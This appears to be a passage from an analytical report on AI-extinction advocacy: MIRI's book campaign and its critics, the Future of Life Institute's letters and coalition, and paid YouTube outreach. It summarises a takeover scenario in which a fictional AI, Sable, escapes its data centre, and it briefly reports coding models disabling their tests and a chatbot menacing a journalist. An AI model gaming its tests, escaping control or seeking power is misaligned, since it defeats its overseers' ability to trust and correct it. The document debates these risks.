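- Policy advisers matter because many politicians cannot judge the technical claims themselves. MIRI hopes most for those with a background in national security, and doesn't expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts.
- The general public can make elected politicians want to act.
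- Technical readers are MIRI's strongest advocates, and it wants them to hold its arguments to a high standard.

Duleba's team divides its output into "rock" and "wave". Rock is material that stays useful for years, such as a website or a book. Wave is interviews and posts that follow the news. Someone might see Soares on television, look up the website, then subscribe to a newsletter that reminds them of the subject. The team started with rock and spent 2025 on the launch of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

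MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service whose subjects include jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to hear about extinction. In the same quarter, MIRI's leaders appeared on Fox News, on the left-wing British outlet Novara Media and at a meeting of chief executives. Soares also took part in a debate that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed by endorsing a treaty against superintelligence.

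Because US law limits how much a charity of its type can spend on lobbying, MIRI has advised allied groups instead of setting up a policy division. In its 2024 strategy, it also ruled out investing in protests, which Duleba thought did not suit MIRI's strengths, though some of its staff joined them as individuals. By June 2026, however, MIRI's newsletter was advertising a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, with the time, the address and a registration link.

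## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the book and its reception

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's first mass-market book, came out in the United States on 16 September 2025 and in Britain two days later. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as concise, at about 60,000 words, and written for a broad audience. He wrote that many people who were alarmed about AI worried about sounding alarmist, and he hoped the book would make it easier for them to speak.

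Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They take no firm position on when someone might build one.

### The argument

Peter Wildeford, who reviewed the book, laid out its case in numbered steps. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book by the MIRI researcher Max Harms, reproduces them. They run roughly as follows:

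1. **Engineers grow AI systems; they do not design them.** When a chatbot threatens a journalist, its makers have no faulty line of code to correct, only billions of numbers that training has set.
2. **Training does not reliably produce the goals its makers intended.** A system that pursues goals tends to get better results, so training favours systems that do. But many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour in training and to very different behaviour later. Natural selection favoured people who had children, and their descendants invented contraception.
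3. **Almost any goal gives a system a reason to want power.** Besides keeping people from its off switch, it needs resources that people use, so it could have reason to remove them without hating them.
4. **A much more capable system would win.** The authors do not claim to know how, and compare this to playing a strong chess program.
5. **People would get only one attempt.** Engineers usually learn from bridges that fall down and rockets that explode. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.
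6. **Nobody should build it.** Governments should agree to halt large-scale AI development everywhere and check that others comply.

Few researchers dispute the first step. Most of the disagreement is about how badly training misses its target, whether there is only one attempt, and how the authors go from saying this could kill everyone to saying it will.

The middle of the book tells a story about Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company named Galvanic. The engineers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. It realises that it wants new skills and finds a way out of its data centre, and within months people have lost control of the world. Harms says the authors deliberately kept Sable from improving itself much until after it had won, to show that the danger does not depend on an AI rapidly redesigning itself.

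The proposed halt would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the rule would not affect home computers. The book's online supplement says people could keep using ChatGPT and that the authors would exempt medical AI with adequate oversight.

### A launch run as a campaign

MIRI announced the book in May 2025 and asked its supporters to pre-order it, four months before publication. In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Bensinger explained that bestseller lists count pre-orders as first-week sales, so a whole summer's orders would count towards one week's ranking. Early orders also affect how many copies the publisher prints and, according to Soares, how prominently shops display them. Bensinger expected 10,000 pre-orders to put the book on the bestseller list, 20,000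 to make that almost certain, and 50,000 to make the book "the talk of the town". He wanted individual purchases because bulk orders would not help.

In a newsletter that summer, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's staff called the book their "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". They offered online events to people who had pre-ordered it and ran a competition to design advertisements.

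One entrant proposed a billboard saying that superintelligence was close and would kill everyone. A MIRI employee who helped choose the advertisements suggested "may be close" instead. The employee argued that the public hears every claim in an advertisement as equally certain and will reject the whole story if one part proves false. MIRI is much surer of what a superintelligence would do than of when it will arrive. The entrant replied that people do not act without a sense of urgency, and said they would rather have 20 readers who felt they had to act at once than 100 who were convinced but felt no hurry.

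MIRI collected endorsements from people whom officials and general readers might already trust. They included a retired three-star general, the former White House adviser Fiona Hill, the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. MIRI had already placed particular hope in advisers with a national security background as part of its strategy, which helps explain the choice of the general. Stephen Fry and Whoopi Goldberg, who also gave endorsements, could reach people who don't read policy papers.

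During the launch, critics on LessWrong questioned the book's endorsements because a publicist can approach any number of famous people and print only the praise. A supporter compared the endorsements to job references, which are useful even though the applicant chooses them. A critic replied that an applicant can choose from only a few former employers, who know the applicant's work. A MIRI employee said the staff had sent the book to relatively few people, mostly without knowing their views on AI, and had received few negative reactions. But some recipients never replied and may have disliked it.

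Several endorsers of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made weaker claims than its title. Yoshua Bengio called the book a "thought-provoking scenario". The book's website quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier praising a "sober but highly readable book" on the real risks of AI, though he had written in 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. The endorsements are therefore better evidence that respectable people would publicly endorse such a book than that its conclusion is right. MIRI also wanted to show that such people would endorse it, because it thought fear of looking silly kept people quiet. A commenter involved in the book campaign said that some other early readers had found the book compelling but not wholly convincing, and did not want to say so in public.

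On publication day, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions and, in some cases, free copies and help with running meetings. It also asked readers to post reviews and make videos, and told them not to worry about polishing their message. The website carries a long supplement that answers objections chapter by chapter, and MIRI published an annotated draft treaty there for the launch. MIRI also used the site to ask readers to pledge to march in Washington if enough others did the same, a condition that lets organisers avoid a march of a few dozen people.

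### How many people it reached

The book entered the New York Times lists dated 5 October 2025 at seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks are the best independent figures for its sales, but they only compare it with other books sold that week, and the pre-order campaign had concentrated its buyers in the first week. If the publisher's rule of thumb was right, the book probably sold something like 10,000 copies or more that week. The ranks don't show how many people had bought it by Christmas, or in which countries.

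A commenter on the post noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and asked what a place on the bestseller list meant. Another reader replied that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock. A place on the list can therefore lead to more sales.

The remaining evidence about sales comes from people with an interest in the book's success. Bourgon (2025), in *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported that strong early pre-orders surprised some of the publisher's staff, but he gave no number and wondered whether the initial boost would last. On release day, MIRI said that translations were being prepared. The bookseller The Nile's page for the book gave 17 September 2026 as the release date of a Vintage paperback. Apple Books' page for the book carries the American publisher's list of honours, including places among The New Yorker's and The Guardian's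 best books of 2025.

Yudkowsky and Soares probably reached more people through interviews than through the book. Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky for the New York Times and interviewed him on the podcast Hard Fork. Soares went on War Room, the podcast of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. MIRI (2025) also lists The Ezra Klein Show, Sam Harris's Making Sense and the video maker Hank Green among its favourite appearances, and says the authors' appearances drew "millions of views". View counts do not show how many people heard the whole argument, because they can include people who stopped after a minute and count people who watched several interviews more than once.

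### Objections to the argument

Journalists disagreed sharply about the book. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, found its claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicts. The Atlantic published an edited excerpt from the second chapter and then a review by Adam Becker, who wrote that the authors were sincere but simply wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thought the situation was worrying but much less so than the authors suggested. Steven Levy of Wired thought their scenarios too bizarre to be true but could not be sure the authors were wrong.

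Clara Collier, who shares much of the authors' concern, wrote the most detailed hostile review, *More Was Possible*, for Asterisk magazine. She argues that the book's claim about a single attempt depends on AI making a sudden jump in ability. If progress is gradual, she says, developers can test their methods on systems nearly as capable as the dangerous one and survive the failures. She complains that the book spends two sentences of its introduction on the idea of a sudden jump and never defends it. After seeing an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not depend on a sudden jump.

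Harms makes the same reply at length, comparing the problem to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers had learned from earlier space flights would be useful, but a mistake would still kill everyone. Work on today's AI can likewise be relevant and still fall short. Harms adds that steady progress need not be slow, and that a small failed takeover by a weak system would give people no real experience of a system strong enough to succeed.

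In a comment under his post, Collier conceded that she had described MIRI's position as more extreme than it was. She still thought the argument needed a sharp break between the first dangerous system and those before it. She also questioned whether intelligence alone was enough to take over the world. Biologists had told her that designing the kind of weapon in MIRI's stories would take many slow laboratory experiments, which an AI could not skip by thinking harder. So there might be a long period in which AIs outperform human experts but still cannot defeat humanity, giving people time to respond.

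The two sides even read the story of Sable differently. Collier read it as the story of a new kind of mind that wakes up overnight with abilities no earlier system had. She asked why, if Sable were only a stronger version of existing systems, lessons from those systems would not help to contain it. Another commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable had probably had similar thoughts but could not act on them, and that its makers had combined three fairly ordinary technical advances.

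Harms is right that nobody can try again after a system has taken over, but neither he nor the book shows that people couldn't learn enough beforehand. Collier would have accepted a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies, and much of Collier's criticism concerns the word "will". Harms says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Collier and Harms therefore disagree less about the danger than the tone of their exchange suggests.

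Collier also thinks the book uses evidence from current AI selectively. The book cites Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told Roose to leave his wife, as a sign that training produces alien minds. She answers that jealousy is a very human failing, that chatbots learn from human writing, and that hostility like Sydney's has become extremely rare. Harms doubts that anybody knows what Sydney's motives were, or whether it had any. He points to newer faults, such as programming models that quietly disable the tests they are supposed to pass. His examples show that the problem persists, but not that it will grow into a wish to remove humanity.

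Critics also objected to the book's proposed remedy. Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations think the chip limit would be impossible to enforce and would ruin the world economy. Harms replies that giving up future gains is different from becoming poorer, though he accepts that the share prices of Nvidia and other technology companies would fall. The Spectator Australia objected that the plan for military strikes on countries that break the rules could start a nuclear war. The authors expect leaders to comply because none of them wants to die along with their families, but this reasoning works only if leaders accept the book's argument about the danger.

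### Objections to the book as persuasion

For a campaign, it matters whether the book convinces people as well as whether its claim is true, though The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the claim's truth as the only question that matters. Transformer's *Book Review* said that the book should be a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a sympathetic reader had hoped for a clear account of how modern AI works and why experts fear it, but did not find one. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared reading the book to being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip.

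Other reviewers praised the same prose. Ian Leslie of The Observer found it "a lot of fun", although it did not convince him. One early reader, who had helped with the book and had followed the subject for years without quite grasping the technical side, said a draft was the first thing that let them follow the whole argument from blind training to unwanted drives. Neither professional critics nor longtime followers of Yudkowsky represent the intended audience well, and Collier admits that she cannot guess what newcomers will think of the book.

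She still considers it less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts, and recommends those instead. Harms answers that the book is short and straightforward because it leaves out side arguments, and he repeatedly refers readers to the online supplement for the rest. This is a reasonable way to write for beginners, but a sceptic may never look at the supplement, and will then judge the case without seeing some of its best replies.

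This stems from an older disagreement between MIRI and its more moderate allies over how bluntly to speak. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who recommended the book, notes in *Book Review* that each side says what it believes and also thinks its own message is better public relations.

One supporter later blamed other AI safety people for wasting the book's publicity. The supporter wrote that they had answered a memorable slogan with caveats and alternative scenarios when they should have joined in and saved the details for later. But many of them did not think the slogan was true, and critics could easily have attacked a campaign that asked them to pretend it was.

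### What the book changed

In a December 2025 fundraising post, MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence but saw promising signs. It reported that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that its staff found friends and strangers more aware of the issue, and that conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier. MIRI also said several members of Congress had told it that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking.

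The last of these is the most specific, but MIRI does not name the members or say what they did differently. The prominent security officials who publicly praised the book, such as Hill and the general, had already left office. Politicians also tend to be polite to authors about their books. A speech that used the book's argument, or a member citing the book to explain a vote, would be stronger evidence.

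In late November 2025, Bourgon testified at the Canadian hearings ControlAI says it prompted. The book may have made him a more attractive witness, but MIRI does not claim the book led to his invitation.

MIRI says the phrase "grown, not crafted", the book's description of modern AI, has increasingly entered public discussion. This sign is easier to trace because somebody could count how often the phrase appeared in newspapers and parliamentary records before and after September 2025, though other AI researchers also describe their systems as grown. MIRI gives no such count, but its list of jobs to fill in 2026 included someone to measure which messages and arguments were working.

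The authors had not expected the book to make money for MIRI, and producing and promoting it cost far more than it brought in. MIRI's December fundraiser, its first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching money on offer, but fell well short of its $6 million target. Other groups also tried to build on the book's readership. The Center for AI Safety, for example, uses its page *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* to invite people who have read the book to join its mailing list.

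The book's effect is hard to separate from that of other events the same autumn. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence a few weeks after the launch, ControlAI was briefing lawmakers throughout, and AI companies kept releasing stronger models. Any of these could have made a congressional aide more willing to talk about extinction. MIRI could have learned more by sending early copies to a random half of congressional offices and comparing what the two halves said and did. If translations appear at different times, researchers could also survey people in one country before and after publication and compare them with people in a similar country where the book has not yet come out.

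## The Future of Life Institute's open letters and coalition

The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence five weeks after MIRI's book came out. The institute had been collecting signatures for statements about AI for about a decade, at first mostly from experts.

The institute's founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Future of Life Institute*, a profile archived in March 2022, describes its work as mostly grants, education and policy advocacy in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. It also ran conferences, the first in Puerto Rico in January 2015. After ChatGPT, it put much more effort into reaching the public. Its newsletter had more than 25,000 subscribers in March 2023, according to *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023), and the institute now claims more than 70,000 on its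 website.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue.

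The institute's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Two days after the release, the institute announced that over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, which suggests it thought their names would add credibility.

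The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested afterwards that a pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation, as PauseAI later proposed. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but admitted that the reforms it wanted, such as new regulators and a system for tracking large computers, would take longer. A pause long enough to complete them would bring back the worry about China. The institute answered that a pause could build political will for the reforms even if it ended before they were complete.

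*Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, written by a supporter, says that a pause by a few labs acting on their own would probably have done harm. Its main aim is for humanity to get better at coordinating a pause. The letter's condition that all key developers take part addressed this risk, but it also gave each company a reason to wait for the others.

Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added names to the list of signatories without permission. Some genuine signatories then qualified their support. The institute now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or the person has publicly declared signing the letter.

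Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* put the letter's total above 33,000 signatures in autumn 2025, but the institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The institute may have removed some entries, but the letter had stopped attracting many new names.

No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, unveiled his AI company, xAI, that July.

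### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is about thirty words long, with a short preamble. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it.

| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
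| Who should act | AI labs, or governments if the labs do not | Not specified |
| For how long | At least six months | At least until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
| Signatures in mid-2026 | 31,810 | 71,390 or 134,015, depending on the page |

The second demand is stricter but affects fewer systems. By October 2025 companies had released many models stronger than GPT-4, and the statement does not restrict them, so someone who uses a chatbot every day could sign it without giving anything up. The statement also has no deadline, so critics cannot declare it a failure after a set period, as they could with the 2023 letter after six months.

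The statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban, but does not specify who would decide that scientists agree or how many people must be in favour. Even if both conditions were met, the statement would not require governments to lift the ban.

Signatories interpreted the superintelligence statement differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). A blogger who signed it wrote that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying was very low, though not zero (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 2025). That is a different test, because scientists could wrongly agree that a system was safe.

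The institute published two definitions of superintelligence. The statement's preamble defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release's definition only requires it to outperform them at "most" such tasks, so a ban based on that definition would start earlier.

This time the institute looked for signatories well beyond science and business. It recruited Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former top US military officer, also signed, as did two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am. The institute's press release does not name the head of any leading AI company, although three such heads had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about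 extinction in 2023.

Signatures came in quickly at first. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 at the launch on 22 October, and the institute claimed 15,000 that evening. The total soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, gave supporters ready-made posts and a template for adding their organisation's logo.

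The later totals are harder to interpret. The statement's own site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, but the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 in August. Signatures may have surged amid that summer's many AI news stories, or the two pages may count different things. The smaller total includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō, a group that runs online petitions. The forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) suggested that Ekō checked signatures less strictly, but Ekō's signatures make up only 7 percent of the smaller total, so they cannot explain the gap.

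### Why the institute wanted opponents to sign together

In its newsletter, the institute asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. Republicans who hear about AI risk only from Democrats may take it for a Democratic cause, and vice versa, but that is harder to believe when both Bannon and Rice have signed. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures counter the older suspicion that only cranks worry about AI. Like the Center for AI Safety in 2023, the institute wanted to create "common knowledge", this time of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence.

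The message reached people outside the usual audience for AI safety. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, covered the statement. Miotti of ControlAI later cited the signatures of Bannon, Mullen and Rice as evidence of political momentum behind a ban. But news coverage does not show that readers changed their minds. Bannon and Rice could both want superintelligence stopped but disagree about which agency should stop it or whether to negotiate with China.

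### From experts to unions and churches

In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. The guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises reporting by The Verge. The institute had invited technology executives to its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, but this time it deliberately left them out. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its futures programme, said corporate influence had dominated the earlier discussions.

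The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute released on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings. One principle repeats the 2025 demand on superintelligence almost word for word. Others would require off-switches for powerful systems and forbid designs that let AI copy or improve itself without human control. The declaration also calls for testing chatbots before release for harm to users' mental health, labelling AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

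In 2023, the institute had to answer whether its letter ignored AI's present harms. Most of its 2026 declaration is about children, privacy, jobs and corporate power, and much of it concerns harms that do not depend on superintelligence. The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration's principles or preamble. It was also absent from the 2023 letter, but the preamble to the 2025 statement included it at the end of a list of worries.

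The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, endorsed the declaration. So did the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, PauseAI, ControlAI and Evitable. The full list of organisations also includes several duplicates, a photography business, a travel website and an entry that reads only "Self". Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but said that parts of it, including those on liability, needed more work before they could become policy.

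On 15 September 2026, the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to push Congress to act faster, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). The programme included speakers from both parties, religious leaders, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The Archbishop of San Francisco and the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the teachers' union were also in the line-up, according to The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was due to appear.

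The politicians agreed that somebody should restrain the companies but proposed different remedies. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wanted to ban AI systems too powerful for humans to control, and had already announced a bill with Sanders. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, was promoting a milder bill, written with a Republican, to bring in independent evaluators for frontier models. Chip Roy, a Republican from Texas, spoke about the dignity of work and his constituents' complaints about data centres. He also wondered whether AI executives who called for restraint wanted a monopoly, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*.

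Others shared Roy's suspicion. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and got a monopoly that lasted 70 years. His point applies more to AI companies that ask for rules than to the institute, which had kept those companies out of the New Orleans meeting and put a principle against regulatory capture in the declaration. But established companies may find rules easier to comply with than small rivals do, whoever writes them.

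Republicans who attended took a political risk. President Trump had spent the previous day calling fears about AI a hoax, and Roy said some of his free-market Republican friends had scolded him. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. The assembly may have encouraged her, but so may the calls for slower development that several AI chief executives had made that weekend, or Coxon's resignation, which was still in the news.

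### Advertising

The institute also paid to reach people who don't read open letters. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, which it called a multimillion-dollar nationwide campaign for AI safety rules at federal and state level. A cryptocurrency gift from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had made the institute unusually rich in 2021. The declaration's website directs readers who want to join the "pro-human movement" to the campaign's site, where they can sign up to a mailing list, so the institute can contact them again after an advertisement or news story has caught their attention.

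In March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps, according to the institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*. The project gives the institute a working relationship with a prominent Republican, though it has little to do with superintelligence.

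The institute could test whether its advertisements worked by showing them in randomly chosen districts before others, in a trial like the one MIRI could have run with its book. The amount spent does not measure the advertisements' effect, and sign-ups alone would mostly count people who already agreed.

### Did the 2023 letter fail?

Critics say the 2023 letter failed, and judged by its main demand, they are right. The institute wrote at the time that its "central hope" was for competing companies to pause and coordinate on safety, and they did not. In April 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not say the letter was the reason. Company records from that spring could settle whether the letter had any effect on the labs. The critics would be partly wrong if the records showed that a lab postponed a large training run because of it.

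Defenders reply that the letter changed what people could say in public. The institute offered early examples, saying that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had used the letter to urge governments to act faster on its AI ethics principles. In the same week, a policy group asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, but it had probably been preparing its complaint before the letter came out, so UNESCO's use of the letter is better evidence. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement followed within about two months, but GPT-4's release two weeks before the letter had given people another reason to speak.

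Testimony from people who had stayed silent before the March letter would support the defenders, particularly if signatories of the May statement said the letter had made them willing to sign. A researcher could also count how often politicians and newspapers raised the idea of a pause after GPT-4's release, and see whether the number jumped when the letter appeared. The defenders' claim would be much weaker if the idea was already spreading just as fast, or if it disappeared once the letter left the news.

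Politicians now say more about pausing AI. In autumn 2026 Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But her call came more than three years after the letter, and followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The letter probably made a pause easier to discuss in spring 2023, when few prominent people had asked for one, but it explains much less of what politicians were saying by late 2026.

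## Paid videos and online creators

Open letters mostly reach people who follow the news, so since 2025 campaigners have also been paying for online videos. Videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid an outside creator to make in 2025 drew 1.6 million. Both figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of an April 2026 Washington Post report.

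Miotti told the Post that creators are a big part of how the public, himself included, gets information. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the research group Palisade, thinks there are now plenty of studies of how AI can evade human control, but too few people who can explain them. Creators can also reach people campaigners rarely meet. Janet Oganah, who talks about AI and work on TikTok, has an audience that is about 70 percent women and includes many viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora.

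Campaigns are also paying for regular viewers' trust in a presenter, and advertisers' prices give a rough idea of what that trust is worth. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, said a sponsor might pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video that gets a million views. He said sponsors might pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips, whose makers have little influence over their followers. He gave these figures in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a study of what such channels cost. At the long-video rate, a video with 1.6 million views would cost roughly $50,000 to $110,000, though ControlAI may have paid more or less.

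### Three ways to pay for a video

ControlAI paid for an episode of SciShow, an independent science channel presented by Hank Green. The episode drew 1.8 million views, and Green sent viewers to ControlAI at the end. ControlAI says it briefs creators and helps them produce their videos.

According to Andrea, ControlAI published 14 videos between December 2024 and January 2026 with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. This total doesn't measure how many people watched, because someone who follows three of the channels is counted three times and many subscribers never see a particular video. A video can also get far more views than its channel has subscribers. AI Species has just over 300,000 subscribers, but one of its videos drew 10 million views. The two ControlAI collaborations with published figures drew 3.4 million views together, and some people may have watched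 both.

A non-profit can also run its own channel. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, started AI in Context in 2025 with Aric Floyd as presenter. Its first long video dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI progress runs out of control. The video cost about $126,000, including roughly $75,000 of staff time. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but 80,000 Hours later reported more than 10 million. It also reported more than 3 million for a second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The team then made a third because it felt that the first two had touched on its main argument without explaining it in full. A charity that sponsored someone else's channel would have had to persuade the creator to make such a video.

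Rational Animations, a more expensive example, makes animated films about AI and other subjects. It told Abramovitch that it had received about $4.4 million in grants. It has also made a video with ControlAI, so a campaign can pay for a video on a channel that grants already fund.

The third option is a grant to a specialist creator. Michaël Trazzi, who interviews AI researchers and made a documentary about a Californian AI bill, asked for $2,000 a week on the funding platform Manifund to post short videos on TikTok. He posted about one a day, mostly clips from other people's interviews. The Future of Life Institute makes similar grants and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, according to its application form. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told the Post that it had funded 30 projects since 2025.

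### What a dollar buys

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, who gives out grants through Manifund, and Austin Chen, who works there, tried to compare how cost-effective these channels were. Both had a stake in the result. In the newsletter version, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen says that videos are among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might run a fellowship for creators. Mox, the San Francisco venue he had in mind for it, later advertised three months of paid work for twenty creators, arguing that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing.

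The study counts "quality-adjusted viewer minutes":

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the minutes that people watched. When creators did not send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched a third of each video. The other three terms are his judgements:

- **Qa, the audience.** A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career counts for more.
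- **Qf, fidelity.** This is the value of a minute of the video compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to specialise in AI safety.
- **Qm, the message.** This runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one the rater most wants people to hear.

Abramovitch divided the result by the channel's costs, including an assumed salary for creators who worked unpaid. He found that good channels produced around 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. He estimated that a dollar buys about 8 ordinary minutes when spent promoting existing videos on YouTube, and about 24 minutes, adjusted for the American audience, when spent on a Super Bowl advertisement. These figures overstate the channels' advantage over YouTube promotion, because he gave every channel's audience a weight of at least 2 but did not weight the promoted minutes.

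The result for Trazzi's TikTok account depends heavily on the weights. He reported 4.15 million minutes of viewing over a period for which Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, or about 160 minutes per dollar. The study's combined weight of 0.1 reduces this to 16 adjusted minutes per dollar, fewer than a Super Bowl advertisement. Trazzi proposed weights of 3 for the audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for the message. These multiply to about 1, which leaves his result at about 160, within the study's range for good channels.

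They disagreed most about fidelity. Abramovitch gave the account 0.1 because he thought podcast clips conveyed the message poorly. If he had accepted Trazzi's 0.45 and changed nothing else, the account would have scored 72. Trazzi argued that most viewing time came from clips of one to four minutes, which often explain an idea more crisply than a typical podcast minute. He had an interest in a high score, and had halved his first estimate after another commenter challenged it.

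Rational Animations came eighth with or without the weights because, according to Abramovitch, it had spent more than all the other channels combined. A commenter re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, which ignores the weights and the length of the videos. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217 views per dollar, followed by AI in Context with 36 and AI Species with 35, while Rational Animations got 5. The study's finding that short clips are poor value therefore depends on counting minutes, but AI in Context and AI Species do well by either measure.

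Abramovitch put the costs of Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, at $750,000 and subtracted $500,000 in revenue, which tripled its score. Subtracting revenue is reasonable for a donor who wants to know how much support a show needs, but the result is less useful to a campaign estimating what a similar show would cost to start.

The study's data also contained large errors. Miles replied that viewers had watched his channel for 46 million minutes, while the study had estimated 32 million. His appearances on another channel, Computerphile, brought the total to about 144 million. He thought he had received about $300,000 in grants, compared with the study's figure of $1 million, though Chen said the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time.

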